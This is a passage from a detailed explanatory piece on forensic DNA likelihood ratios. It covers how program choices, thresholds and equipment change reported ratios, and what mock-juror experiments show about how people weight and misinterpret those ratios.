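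A proficiency test left those decisions to the participants. They received a four-person mixture in which some alleles had dropped out, and assumed three, four or five contributors. Their LRs ranged from 10^2 to 10^28, and seven results wrongly favoured the proposition that a true contributor had not contributed. The participants used several programs and different propositions, so the results cannot show how much of the spread came from each choice. But the test is closer to casework, where no organiser fixes the inputs.

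The LR also depends on the equipment. Another team profiled 30 samples with both a rapid DNA instrument and the usual laboratory process, then ran the same program on both sets of charts. The LRs for nine samples appeared to differ by at least 10 orders of magnitude. Butler and colleagues note that this was a research study, and they do not suggest using rapid instruments for mixtures.

Their review warns against assuming that experts' LRs in a particular case will be close enough to lead to the same conclusion. It also suggests that a difference of several orders of magnitude may be acceptable when an LR is above 10^20, but matters more when the LR is below 100. The comparisons give jurors more reason to worry about the program when a faint mixture produces a modest LR than when a good sample produces an enormous one.

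### What a lower bound leaves out

Some experts report a lower bound on the LR instead of the program's best estimate. The bound accounts for only some of the reasons an LR can vary, so it is not a worst case, though a juror might take it as one.

STRmix searches the possible genotypes partly at random, so two runs on the same data give slightly different LRs. The allele frequencies are also uncertain because they come from a sample of the population. Butler and colleagues describe the lower bound on the LR as an adjustment for "sampling uncertainty". In STRmix, this bound can account for the random search and for which people happened to be in the database, but not for the possibility that the analyst should have chosen a different threshold, number of contributors or program.

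In the twenty-locus example, suppose the allele frequencies of 0.1 came from a database of 200 people. A standard approximation would then give a 95% lower bound on the likelihood ratio of about 2 × 10^33, roughly a quarter of the original 10^34. The table compares this reduction with the effects of other choices.

| Reason the LR varies | Example | Size of the change | Included in the lower bound? |
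|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | STRmix in three laboratories | Under 10 times in over 92% of results | It can be |
| Size of the database | Twenty loci, 200 people | About 4 times | Yes |
| Reference population | TrueAllele in the drug case | 14 times | No |
| Number of contributors | Drug case, two or three people at 25 rfu | About 6,000 times | No |
| Threshold | Drug case, 40 or 25 rfu | About 14,000 times | No |
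| Program | MaSTR and EuroForMix, one mixture | About 10^12 times | No |

The drug case shows that a bound can mislead. The analyst reported 1 in 24, but the STRmix group gives the LR as 0.11, or about 1 in 9. The 1 in 24 was probably the lower bound and 0.11 the best estimate, which would put the two less than a factor of 3 apart. Lowering the threshold to 25 rfu then produced 1 in 125,000, about 5,000 times below the bound.

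At the time, STRmix did not give users an upper bound, which would have been the cautious figure for this LR. The group said it was considering whether to add one and knew of no guidance on which bound to report for an LR below 1. It says it prefers a best estimate to either bound partly because a phrase such as "average LR" may remind people that other values are possible.

No wider bound could cover every defensible model, because nobody can list them all. Butler and colleagues say that the accuracy of an LR in a real case cannot be determined, and that the best guide is how the system performed on similar samples from known people. To check that performance independently, outsiders would need details such as the amount of DNA, the number of contributors, the threshold and the LR for each test. Few forensic laboratories publish their validation data, and the summaries Butler and colleagues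 found did not contain enough detail for such a check.

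## How much weight mock jurors give to large likelihood ratios

In most experiments, people who hear a likelihood ratio (LR) change their minds far less than Bayes' theorem requires. Mock jurors who hear an LR of 1 million often respond as if it were below ten. These experiments tested ratios smaller than 800 octillion, so they don't directly show whether jurors treat a ratio that large as certainty.

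### Working out the weight from two answers

Researchers ask a participant for the odds that the defendant is the source, or is guilty, once before the forensic evidence and once after it. Dividing the second answer by the first gives the effective LR, which is the ratio that would have justified the change:

effective LR = posterior odds / prior odds.

Suppose a participant reads about a burglary and thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the blood on a broken window is the defendant's. An expert then reports an LR of 1 million, and the participant raises the estimate to 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. The effective LR is the new odds divided by the old odds, 1.5/0.25 = 6. An LR of 1 million should have raised the odds to 250,000 to 1.

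The difference between one large LR and another lies almost entirely between 99% and 100% on the probability scale, as the table shows for someone who starts at 20%. Even so, the participant may well feel that tripling the estimate was a strong response.

| Estimate after the evidence | Effective LR |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6 |
| 90% | 36 |
| 99% | 396 |
| 99.9% | about 4,000 |
| 99.9996% | 1 million |

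### What 17 papers found

For their 2025 review, Morrison and colleagues looked for experiments that gave participants a numerical likelihood ratio. They started with studies they already knew, searched the reference lists of those studies, and ended up with 17 papers published between 1996 and 2025. Several of the reviewers had run some of the experiments.

Eleven of the papers tested whether people give more weight to a larger LR, and with a few exceptions they do. Nine tested whether people give an LR the weight that Bayes' theorem prescribes. In eight of those nine, the average effective LR was always weaker than the LR the expert presented, and usually much weaker. The possible exception is a 2016 paper by Bayer and colleagues, whose answer scales were so inconsistent that the reviewers could not tell how the effective LRs had been calculated.

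The table gives some of the review's figures. Dale Nance and Scott Morris ran the first and third experiments, in which the participants were former jurors or people from jury pools. Agnes Bali and colleagues ran the second.

| Presented LR | Median effective LR | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.5 to 9.0 | Nance and Morris, 2002 |
| 100 | Below 10 | Bali and colleagues, 2021 |
| 40,000 | 7.0 | Nance and Morris, 2005 |
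| 1 million | Often below 10 | Several comparisons |

An LR of 40,000 had about the same effect on mock jurors as an LR of 25, although it is 1,600 times as large. The two LRs were tested in separate experiments with different cases, so the comparison is rough.

Most of the experiments gave participants a short written account of a case. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, used videoed testimony instead, about whether a recorded voice was the suspect's. Participants who heard an LR of 3,000 tended to give it more weight than others gave an LR of 30, but most people's effective LR was still below the one they had heard. Of 272 participants who received no explanation of what an LR means, only two appeared to use the number at face value. (That count leaves out people who started at even odds, because the prosecutor's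 fallacy would have led them to the same answer as Bayes' theorem.)

The largest LR in any of the 17 papers was 10 million. DNA software often reports ratios many orders of magnitude higher, so the review contains no direct evidence about how people respond to a number like 800 octillion.

### Shoeprints of very different strength

The experiments by Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, are among the few that compared more than two LRs. In the first, 494 undergraduates and online recruits read a summary of a larceny trial in which an expert compared a shoeprint with the defendant's shoe. The expert gave the strength of the evidence either as a number or in words from a standard British scale:

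- 4.5, or "weak or limited" support,
- 450, or "moderately strong" support, or
- 495,000, or "very strong" support.

Participants' opinions changed much less than Bayes' theorem would predict. An LR of 450 had more effect than one of 4.5, but 495,000 had no more effect than 450. The difference between 450 and 495,000 could decide the case for a careful juror, because if the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, an LR of 450 gives a probability of 31% and an LR of 495,000 gives 99.8%.

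When evidence of guilt was weak, many people took it as evidence of innocence, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. An LR of 4.5 should take a juror from even odds to a probability of 82%. Participants who saw the number became slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty. But after reading that the shoeprint gave "weak or limited" support, over half thought guilt less likely than before, according to Perkins's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an account of a talk by Martire.

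A second experiment, with 411 participants, also included evidence in the defendant's favour. People misread weak evidence of guilt but not weak evidence of innocence. Martire and colleagues think this may be because jurors expect the prosecution to bring its best evidence, so a weak result disappoints them and they count it against the prosecution. That might be a reasonable way to judge the prosecution's case as a whole, but the shoeprint is still evidence against the defendant.

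Martire's group found the weak evidence effect again in 2014, in an experiment with 404 participants and a burglary trial. Morrison and colleagues report that 64% of those who read only the words "weak or limited" treated the evidence as pointing the wrong way, compared with 13% of those who saw a number. They add that some of the wrong-way answers in online experiments may come from inattentive participants. The effect matters little for an LR in the billions, but it could matter for a faint DNA mixture with an LR of 5 or 10.

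### Whether jurors register how big the number is

Morrison and colleagues suggest that LRs below some threshold all have roughly the same small effect on people, and LRs above it all have roughly the same larger effect. They place the threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. One can arrive at that range from three comparisons.

| LRs compared | Did the larger one get more weight? | Where a single step would have to be |
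|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and 450 | Yes | Between 4.5 and 450 |
| 450 and 495,000 | No | Below 450 or above 495,000 |
| 100 and 1 million | Usually | Between 100 and 1 million |

Only a threshold between 100 and 450 fits all three rows. If the hypothesis is right, jurors notice that a number is big but not how big it is, so they would give an LR of 500 from a faint mixture the same weight as an LR of an octillion from a clean sample.

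Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2020) gave 591 people an LR of 5,500 in one experiment and 584 people an LR of 5.5 million in another. Here too, the review found no sign that the larger number had more effect. This is weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment would be, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Slides on the US Department of Justice's website are more favourable to jurors. They describe Martire's results as early findings of insensitivity to LRs that "have not generalized". Most later experiments did find that people gave more weight to the larger of two LRs, but nearly all of them compared an LR of 100 or less with one in the thousands or millions. People who only distinguished small LRs from large ones would also give more weight to the larger one, so these experiments cannot show that people respond to how large the number is.

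Some results do not fit a step in weight at the proposed threshold. Koehler's 1996 experiment compared LRs of 100 and 1,000, which lie on opposite sides of the threshold, but the larger one did not reliably get more weight. In another study, participants saw two statements side by side and had to pick the stronger. Among those who compared random match probabilities, only 18% thought that 1 in 100,000 was stronger than 1 in 10 million. So most people can rank two large numbers when they see both, but a juror usually hears only one and has to decide what it means for the case.

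Mock jurors' similar responses to different large LRs could also reflect sound reasoning. The risk of a laboratory mistake limits the value of any LR, so a juror who thinks that risk is high should give even an enormous LR little weight. If the juror puts the risk at 10%, an LR of 450 is effectively reduced to 9.8 and an LR of 495,000 to 10. That juror would respond almost identically to the two numbers, as Martire's participants did.

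The two explanations differ in what they predict for small LRs.

| Presented LR | Weight if people respond in a step | Weight if the juror puts the risk of a mistake at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low | 3.6 |
| 50 | Low, the same as for 5 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | High | 9.9 |
| 1 million | High, the same as for 1,000 | 10.0 |

Researchers could distinguish the explanations by testing all four of these LRs, mainly by comparing the effects of 5 and 50. Morrison and colleagues recommend testing at least two values on each side of the threshold. The only experiment in their review that did so, in Ribeiro and colleagues' *Diagnostic Information Versus Likelihood Ratios* (2023), favours a step, since LRs of 5 and 55 had about the same effect. But Morrison and colleagues used that result to form their hypothesis, so it is not an independent test of it.

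A new experiment should also look at individual answers. If one juror's threshold is 100, another's is 1,000 and a third's is 10,000, the average will rise gradually even though each juror's answer jumps at a single threshold. Giving every participant several LRs would reveal these jumps, but it might also encourage participants to compare the numbers in a way that real jurors cannot. Researchers could run one version in which each participant sees a single LR and another in which each sees several.

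### Whether the experiments understate the weight

Many of the experiments asked for a probability between 0 and 100. A participant who answers in whole numbers and avoids the two ends can move at most from 1% to 99%, which is an effective LR of 99 × 99 = 9,801. Such a participant could not have shown that they gave an LR of 1 million its full weight. For someone who starts at 20%, the highest possible effective LR is 396.

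This limit cannot explain medians below ten, because people who start at 20% only have to rise to about 71%, well short of the top of the scale, to show an effective LR of ten. Martire's participants answered in odds, which have no upper limit, and still gave the evidence little weight. The response format does matter, though. In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) found that evidence appeared to carry more weight when participants ticked a step on a scale than when they wrote their own odds.

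An effective LR also cannot be calculated for anyone who answers 100% after the evidence, because the posterior odds are then infinite. When Morrison and colleagues reanalysed the experiment by Bali and colleagues, they had to leave out 15 effective LRs because someone had answered 0% or 100% before or after the evidence. Including those 15 would hardly change the median, but a median of effective LRs is a poor way to find people who went to 100% after hearing the expert, which is exactly what the public defenders fear.

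A more serious problem is that in six of the nine papers that compared people's answers with Bayes' theorem, the questions were about guilt, while the LR concerned only the source of the evidence. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 30% chance that the DNA is the defendant's. If it is, the juror puts the chance of guilt at 80% rather than 100%, because the defendant might have touched the object innocently. If it is not, the juror assumes the defendant is innocent. The probability of guilt is then 24%. An LR of 1 million makes it practically certain that the DNA is the defendant's and raises the probability of guilt to 80%. The odds of guilt rise from about 0.32 to 4, so the effective LR is only about 13, even though the juror used the LR correctly.

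Mock jurors still undervalue LRs when asked about the source of the evidence. Thompson, Grady and Morrison asked participants whether the voice was the suspect's and let them write down their own odds, and most participants gave the LR too little weight. However, the study used modest LRs of 30 and 3,000, and the evidence was not DNA.

Some participants may have had good reason to give the expert's number less than its full weight. In the same voice experiment, people who thought better of the expert and the methods tended to have higher effective LRs. It is sensible to discount an LR from an expert or method one trusts less, but the measure counts all such discounting as a failure to follow the LR. Morrison and colleagues suggest asking participants both for the odds they actually believe and for the odds they would reach if they accepted the expert's LR. A participant who got the second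 answer right but believed lower odds would have understood the number and chosen not to rely on it fully.

Mock jurors who discount an enormous LR to 7 would be justified only if the chance of a mistake or a frame-up that implicates the defendant were about 1 in 7. Most commentators once assumed false positive probabilities of 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, which are far lower, so doubts about the laboratory seem too small to explain the whole discount. A juror who also suspects that police planted the evidence, as the defence alleged in the Simpson trial, could reasonably end up with a single-digit LR, but few cases give grounds for that much suspicion.

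Whether jurors undervalue DNA evidence also depends on whether we compare the weight they give it with the reported LR or with an LR that accounts for possible mistakes. Suppose a laboratory reports an LR of a trillion, the chance of a relevant mistake is 1 in 20, and a juror treats the evidence as if its LR were 50. The juror has given the evidence far less weight than the reported LR implies, but more than it deserves, because the risk of a mistake limits its LR to 20.

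Mock jurors do not always undervalue DNA evidence. *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* (Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson, 2013) reports one experiment with undergraduates and one with members of a county jury pool. Overall, participants gave DNA evidence close to the weight that Bayes' theorem prescribes, but they gave it too much when the probability of a false match through laboratory error was high. Thompson and Newman report that the jury-pool members heard a random match probability of 1 in 1 trillion. That figure is far more extreme than any in the review, which covers only experiments with numerical LRs.

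### Juries that talked the case over

In all the experiments in the review, people answered on their own, whereas jurors discuss the evidence before they decide. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) describes a more realistic experiment with 480 people who had turned up for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware. They watched a 70-minute video of a trial and then deliberated in 60 juries of eight.

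The mock trial was based on a real bank robbery in Connecticut. Police had found two hairs in the hood of a sweatshirt that the robber threw away, and the mitochondrial DNA in them matched the defendant's. People in the same maternal line share mitochondrial DNA, so it distinguishes individuals less well than an ordinary DNA profile. The prosecution's expert said that about 1 white man in 5,072 has the matching type. The defence's expert argued that near matches should count too, which raised the figure to 10 in 5,072, or about 57 men in the area. These figures correspond to LRs of about 5,000 and 500.

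The jurors' median estimate of the probability that the defendant was the robber was 80% before they deliberated and 90% afterwards. Kaye and colleagues concluded that jurors had not generally overvalued the DNA evidence. The defence had helped to keep the estimates down by calling its own expert and telling the jury that the match was worthless.

The experiment cannot show exactly how much weight the jurors gave to the match, because nobody asked for their estimates before they heard about it. If a juror accepted the LR of 500 and assumed that the hairs were the robber's, the right estimate would depend on how that juror judged the other evidence.

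| Prior odds from the other evidence | Correct probability with an LR of 500 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 98% |
| 1 to 56 | 90% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 33% |

An answer of 90% is too low in the first row and much too high in the last. Kaye and colleagues describe the other evidence as relatively weak, but we can't tell from that which row is closest.

They also point out, as evidence that the DNA had not overwhelmed people, that only about a third of jurors put the probability of guilt at 90% or more. That figure can only describe the answers before deliberation. Afterwards, 248 of the 458 jurors whose answers they plot were at 90% or above, including 75 at 100%. Discussion made this group more confident that the defendant was guilty, a change that experiments on isolated individuals would miss. The DNA may not have caused the increase, because the jurors also discussed the other evidence and how the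 match fitted with it.

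## Whether jurors read a large ratio as certainty

A juror can give a likelihood ratio (LR) very little weight and still misunderstand it. Someone might believe that an LR of 1 million means the odds are a million to one that the DNA is the defendant's, and still acquit because of a good alibi. Researchers can study how people interpret an LR by asking them which of several interpretations are correct, or by inferring their interpretation from the odds they give. These methods have produced very different results. In the experiments that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, between 2% and 93% of participants appeared to commit the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats the LR as the odds that the defendant is the source of the DNA.

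### One assault case in twelve versions

Thompson and Newman recruited 541 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them to judge a written case. In the case, an intruder had sexually assaulted a woman in her home, and she had not seen his face clearly. Police suspected a man named Brian Kelly because someone had spotted him nearby. But the victim could not identify him, he did not fit her first description of the attacker, and he had a seemingly credible alibi.

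Participants first read that the laboratory could not compare a trace from the victim's bathroom with Kelly because there was too little of it. Only 3.6% would have convicted him. They then had to suppose that the comparison had worked and had pointed to Kelly. The trace was either DNA on a tap or a shoeprint on a freshly waxed floor. The expert described the evidence as moderate or very strong, in one of three formats.

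| Format | Moderate evidence | Very strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random match probability (RMP) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| LR | 100 | 1 million |
| Words | "moderate support" | "very strong support" |

Under cross-examination, the expert conceded that a coincidence, a laboratory error or planted evidence could incriminate an innocent man, and that his figure covered only coincidence. He added that he had taken great care and that another analyst had checked his work. Participants gave a new verdict and a new estimate of guilt. They then judged whether each of six statements was a correct interpretation of what the expert had said. Three of the incorrect ones, in the version for DNA and an LR of 1 million, were roughly these:

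- **Odds version of the prosecutor's fallacy:** it is 1 million times more likely that the DNA came from Kelly than from a random person.
- **Chance version of the prosecutor's fallacy:** there is only one chance in 1 million that the DNA came from anyone but Kelly.
- **Defense attorney's fallacy:** the DNA has little value as proof of guilt because many other people could have left it.

The defense attorney's fallacy is a mistake because even evidence with an LR of 100 rules out about 99 of every 100 other suspects. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, studied both this fallacy and the prosecutor's fallacy in experiments with undergraduates.

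### What participants thought the expert had said

Most people who heard a number accepted at least one version of the prosecutor's fallacy.

| Format | Accepted at least one version | Odds version | Chance version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR | 86% | 91% | 62% |
| RMP | 78% | 57% | 75% |
| Words | 26% | 18% | 16% |

(The percentages in the first row do not fit together, because the share who accepted at least one version can't be lower than the share who accepted the odds version. The published figures may count slightly different groups of people.)

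Participants also felt confident that they understood the forensic evidence, rating their understanding at 6 out of 7 on average. Yet Hans's *Juries Judging Science* lists probability estimates among the kinds of scientific evidence that jurors find hardest. Cuellar wants experts to report LRs instead of posterior probabilities, but recognises that lay people struggle with LRs. The first row of the table suggests that a correctly worded LR does little by itself to prevent the fallacy.

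Thompson and Newman noticed that people tended to accept the statement that sounded most like the testimony. The odds version resembles an LR and the chance version resembles an RMP, but neither resembles a phrase such as "very strong support". The low acceptance rates among participants who heard only words may therefore have little to do with understanding. A participant who had heard no number could reject "1 million times more likely" because the expert never said it.

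The odds version can also be true on one reading. In the earlier example with ten million other possible sources, an LR of 1 million left only a 9% probability that the defendant was the source. But he was still a million times more likely to be the source than any one of those people, picked in advance and not yet tested. A participant who took "a random person" to mean one particular stranger, no more or less suspect than Kelly apart from the DNA evidence, was right to accept the statement. No similar reading makes the chance version true, but 62% of the people who heard an LR accepted it.

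### How opposite errors can look like caution

Forty-nine percent of participants accepted the defense attorney's fallacy. Thompson and Newman grouped participants by the fallacies they had accepted and compared their verdicts in a table that combines all three formats and both kinds of evidence.

| Fallacy accepted | Participants | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's only | 192 | 32% |
| Defense attorney's only | 97 | 3% |
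| Both | 152 | 5% |
| Neither | 66 | 15% |

Altogether, 83 of these 507 people (16%) voted guilty, almost the same rate as among those who made neither error. Most participants had accepted at least one serious misreading, but the overall rate alone could suggest that they had handled the evidence sensibly.

The average weight that people give an LR can also hide the jurors who greatly overvalue it. Suppose ten jurors start at odds of 1 to 1,000 and hear an LR of 1 million. The correct posterior odds are 1,000 to 1. Three jurors commit the prosecutor's fallacy and end at a million to one, so their effective LR (posterior odds divided by prior odds) is a billion. The other seven dismiss the evidence and keep their original odds, so their effective LR is 1. The median effective LR is 1, and the geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, is about 500. By either measure the group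 appears to have undervalued the evidence, even though three members overvalued it a thousandfold. The low medians in the experiments on weight therefore don't rule out that some jurors hear a large LR as certainty.

Kaye and colleagues showed people a video of a bank robbery trial. Many were inclined to agree with the defence that the DNA match was worthless because dozens of men in the area might have the same type. Fewer mistook the share of the population that the test would exclude, more than 99.98%, for the probability that the defendant was the source.

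Thompson and Newman conclude that such misreadings may play a significant role in decisions to convict. Their data show an association between the two, but participants judged the statements after they had voted, so their verdicts could have influenced those judgments. Someone who had just acquitted Kelly might well have favored a statement that the evidence against him was worth little.

The 152 people who accepted both fallacies are harder to explain. Believing that the DNA almost certainly came from Kelly makes little sense alongside believing that it hardly counts against him because so many others could have left it. Some participants probably approved any statement that sounded plausible. The 152 rarely convicted, which agrees with Thompson and Schumann's finding that the defense attorney's fallacy influences people more than the prosecutor's fallacy when they consider both.

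Accepting the prosecutor's fallacy also did not make most people certain of guilt. Of those who accepted only that fallacy, 68% voted not guilty. About half of all participants estimated the probability of guilt by choosing from a list. Their median answer rose from 1 in 1,000 before the forensic evidence to 1 in 100 after it, and only 15% put the chances at 9 in 10 or higher. Anyone who believed the chance that the trace came from someone else was one in a million, or even one in 100, should have been almost sure that Kelly had been in the bathroom, unless someone had planted the evidence. Many participants seem to have accepted the statement as a summary of the testimony without believing it themselves.

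### A larger number made laboratory error seem less likely

The public defenders whom Jin and Salehi interviewed feared that an enormous LR would leave no room for doubt about anything, including the laboratory. The closest evidence comes from another set of questions in Thompson and Newman's experiment, which asked participants to estimate the chances that a coincidence, a laboratory error or a frame-up would falsely incriminate an innocent man in a case like Kelly's. The options ran from 1 in 10 to 1 in a trillion, followed by "impossible".

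People who had heard the stronger evidence gave lower estimates for coincidence, as they should have. But they also gave lower estimates for laboratory error, even though the expert had said that his figure did not cover it. The difference was modest, with an effect size of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Estimates for a frame-up also fell, but the effect was half as large and barely significant.

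Thompson and Newman were surprised, because they saw no logical reason why a laboratory should make fewer mistakes when a profile is rare. They suggest that people may have assumed that the expert's number already accounted for laboratory error and frame-ups. They also tested whether people adjust their view of each piece of evidence to fit their overall conclusion. Someone who has decided that Kelly is guilty, for example, might play down the risk of a laboratory error. This does not fully explain the result, because stronger evidence went with lower estimates of laboratory error even among people who reached the same verdict, whether guilty or not guilty.

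This test weakens the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a verdict shows only roughly how likely a participant thought Kelly was to be guilty. A participant who acquitted him but put the probability of guilt at 60% had more reason to play down laboratory error than one who put it at 1%, and the stronger evidence may have produced more participants like the first.

A small part of the effect might be justified. An LR of 1 million requires a match on more characteristics than an LR of 100, so an analyst is less likely to produce it by misreading a few peaks. But a swapped sample can give an equally convincing match whether the profile is rare or common.

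The shift can matter a great deal, because the chance of a mistake that implicates the defendant limits how much weight an LR deserves. To use invented figures, a juror who puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 should treat an LR of 1 million as about 1,000. If the juror lowers the chance to 1 in 100,000 because the LR is so large, the juror would treat the same LR as about 91,000. The juror would then be using the LR to dismiss a risk that it does not measure. The experiment compared only LRs of 100 and 1 million. If people notice only that a number is big, an LR in the octillions may lower their estimates of the chance of a mistake no further than 1 million does.

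### Whether the verdict on the evidence fitted people's own beliefs

Thompson and Newman also used the three estimates to work out how much weight each participant ought to have given the evidence. This is a fairer standard than the expert's number, because it allows for a participant who distrusts laboratories or the police. They built a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain events through the probability of each one given the others. The network contains four events:

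- The defendant is guilty or not.
- Someone has framed him or not.
- The trace matches him or not.
- The expert reports a match or not.

The model assumes that a guilty or framed defendant always matches, and that the expert always reports a true match. If nobody framed an innocent defendant, he can still match by coincidence, or fail to match and suffer a false report. With f for the chance of a frame-up, c for the chance of a coincidence and e for the chance of a false report, the weight a participant should give the evidence is

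LR = 1 / [f + c × (1 − f) + e × (1 − c) × (1 − f)].

Without f, this is the earlier formula for laboratory error. If a participant puts the chance of a coincidental match at 1 in a million and each of the other two risks at 1 in 1,000, the LR should be about 500, although the expert said 1 million.

Participants estimated the likelihood of guilt in one of two ways. Some picked from 17 options, from "impossible" through "fifty-fifty" to "certain". Each step changed the odds by a factor of about ten, so an LR of 500 should have moved them up 2.7 steps. Others wrote how many times more likely guilt was than innocence, or the reverse.

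| Response | Evidence | Shortfall from what participants' own beliefs implied |
|---|---|---|
| List of options | DNA | 0.32 of a step, or a factor of about 2 |
| List of options | Shoeprint | 1.47 steps, or a factor of about 30 |
| Written odds | Both combined | Median LR of 1.5, when their beliefs implied 98 |

On the list, the shortfall for DNA was small enough to be due to chance, so Thompson and Newman describe these participants as good Bayesians about DNA and bad ones about shoeprints. But the data are also compatible with a shortfall of up to 0.84 of a step (a factor of about 7), so they don't quite establish that participants gave the DNA evidence its full weight.

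The risk of error can't explain why shoeprints fell so far short, because the model already included each participant's estimates of that risk. Thompson and Newman propose that people also ask whether a type of evidence is credible, which depends on how well it fits what they already know. Television dramas treat DNA as definitive proof, and news reports describe how it has freed innocent prisoners. Shoeprints have no such reputation, and shoes are mass-produced.

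DNA's reputation seems to have affected participants' estimates. When the expert gave a random match probability of 1 in 100 for DNA, participants on average put the chance of a coincidental match slightly below 1 in 1,000, which made the evidence more than ten times stronger than the expert had claimed. For shoeprints, they put the chance of a coincidental match higher than the expert did. A juror's answers can therefore be consistent with one another and still rest on too much trust in DNA.

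The good result for DNA disappears when people write their own odds instead of choosing them from a list. Thompson and Newman blame the written format. Most people wrote a number with one or two digits, and it may be easier to tick "999,999 chances in 1 million" than to think of it. But the list could equally have inflated the answers. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people choose a position on the list, such as two places higher than before, and pay little attention to the numbers. If the steps had been factors of 100, the same two places would have looked like an LR of 10,000. Thompson, who worked on both papers, thought in 2015 that the list was probably the more accurate measure, whereas the 2025 review recommends written odds. An experiment that gave different groups lists with different step sizes could show which view is right.

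### Why estimates of the fallacy run from 2% to 93%

People have long feared that jurors will commit the prosecutor's fallacy. Thompson and colleagues recall that the legal scholar Laurence Tribe expected jurors to mistake the random match probability (RMP) for the probability that the defendant is innocent. How often jurors make this mistake seems to depend mainly on how researchers look for it. The table gives the rates from Morrison and colleagues' review.

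| Experiment | What participants did | LR | RMP | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali and colleagues, 2021 | Judged a written statement | 93% | 74% | 84% |
| Thompson and Newman, 2015 | Judged two written statements | 86% | 78% | 26% |
| Nance and Morris, 2002 | Estimated the probability of guilt | 8% | 2% | Not tested |

According to *What is Successful Communication of Scientific Findings?*, slides by co-author Martire, the experiment by Bali and colleagues had 198 participants. The experiment's results for verbal descriptions of the evidence differ sharply from Thompson and Newman's, which is another reason not to conclude that using words prevents the fallacy.

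Nance and Morris looked for the fallacy in people's own estimates of the probability of guilt, without showing anyone a fallacious statement. The random match probability in their case was 1 in 25, or 4%. A person who takes 4% to be the probability of innocence will put the probability of guilt at 96%. Among people who heard the likelihood ratio of 25 and also received a chart for converting prior probabilities into posterior ones, 9% answered 96%.

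This method can miss people who commit the fallacy but round 96% to 95%, or lower it a little because of an alibi. It can also count people who reason correctly as committing the fallacy, because a juror who starts at even odds and applies an LR of 25 should end at exactly 96%. In *Presenting Forensic Data*, Nance, Ferguson and colleagues describe an experiment with the same design, in which a victim identified the defendant and the defendant's mother gave him an alibi. People who received no forensic evidence put the probability of guilt at 36% on average. For a juror who starts at 36%, the correct answer with an LR of 25 is 93%, only three points below the fallacious one. Nance and Morris had also worded their RMP testimony to discourage the fallacy, so the 2% may be lower than ordinary testimony would produce.

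Other experiments that infer the fallacy from people's estimates also find that a minority commit it. The rates in the video experiment by Thompson and colleagues were 13% and 17%. Nance and Morris (2005) report in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence* that their jury-pool members were not "credulously overwhelmed by the science".

Asking people whether they accept a written statement may suggest an idea they would not have had by themselves. In *Lay Reactions to Quantitative Statements about the Weight of Forensic Science Evidence*, Thompson reports results for a case about a recorded voice in which the LR was 30 or 3,000. Among people shown no graphics, 80% accepted the fallacy that it was that many times more likely that the offender was the suspect. But 72% accepted the correct interpretation, so at least 52% must have accepted both. When the fallacy was worded more technically, as a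 claim that the "same-speaker hypothesis" was that many times more likely to be true, only 42% accepted it. People with a firm but mistaken belief about the LR should have answered similarly for both wordings.

Training helps people recognise the fallacy, but some still miss it. In the 1990s, Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken showed people excerpts from real case transcripts. Morrison and colleagues report that forensic medicine students accepted the fallacious excerpts 69% of the time, forensic science students 32% and criminal justice professionals 15%.

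In two experiments by van Straalen and colleagues, participants read a statement that there was more than a 50% chance that a fingermark belonged to the suspect. About 41% of those given an LR of 5 million accepted it, compared with about 10% of those given an LR of 50. Van Straalen and colleagues counted acceptance as a fallacy, because an LR does not give the probability of a source. Morrison and colleagues object that people could reasonably have combined the LR with their own prior odds. With an LR of 5 million, anyone whose prior odds were better than 1 to 5 million should have put the probability above 50%. The majority who did not accept the statement may have doubted the evidence, or may have understood that the expert had not said this.

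The 93% is therefore a poor estimate of how many jurors would misread an LR on their own, and the 2% to 9% is probably too low. But jurors also hear lawyers and other jurors describe the evidence, and judging written statements is a fairly good imitation of that situation. If most people will accept a fallacious statement as a fair summary of what the expert said, few jurors are likely to object when a prosecutor misstates the LR in a closing speech.

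Morrison and colleagues recommend using cases in which the prior odds are far from even to find out what people conclude by themselves. If participants start at odds of about 1 to 10,000 and hear an LR of 1 million, the correct odds are 100 to 1 and the fallacious odds are 1 million to 1, so the two answers are easy to tell apart. This would not work for an LR of 800 octillion, because both answers would make it practically certain that the DNA was the defendant's. An experiment with a number that large would have to ask people how likely they think the laboratory is to have made a mistake.

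## What jurors do when an error rate is given with the ratio

Suppose an expert tells a jury that the chance of a coincidental DNA match is 1 in a billion, and that the laboratory reports a false match in 2 of every 100 comparisons between different people. The chance of a false match from either cause is about 2 in 100, because coincidence adds almost nothing. The match therefore has a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 50. A juror who combines the two numbers in another way will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

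| What the juror does with the two numbers | Chance of a false match | LR | Probability that the defendant is the source, from prior odds of 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them (correct) | 2 in 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Averages them | 1 in 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Averages the number of zeros | about 4 in a million | about 220,000 | 99.96% |
| Ignores the laboratory's rate | 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 99.99999% |
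| Multiplies them | 2 in 100 billion | 50 billion | over 99.99999% |

Taking the simple average of the two probabilities only doubles the LR. But few jurors will do the calculation, and someone with a vague impression that the truth lies between "2 in 100" and "1 in a billion" may be closer to the third row, where the evidence looks over 4,000 times as strong as it is. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that a coincidence and a mistake both happen, but either one is enough to incriminate an innocent person.

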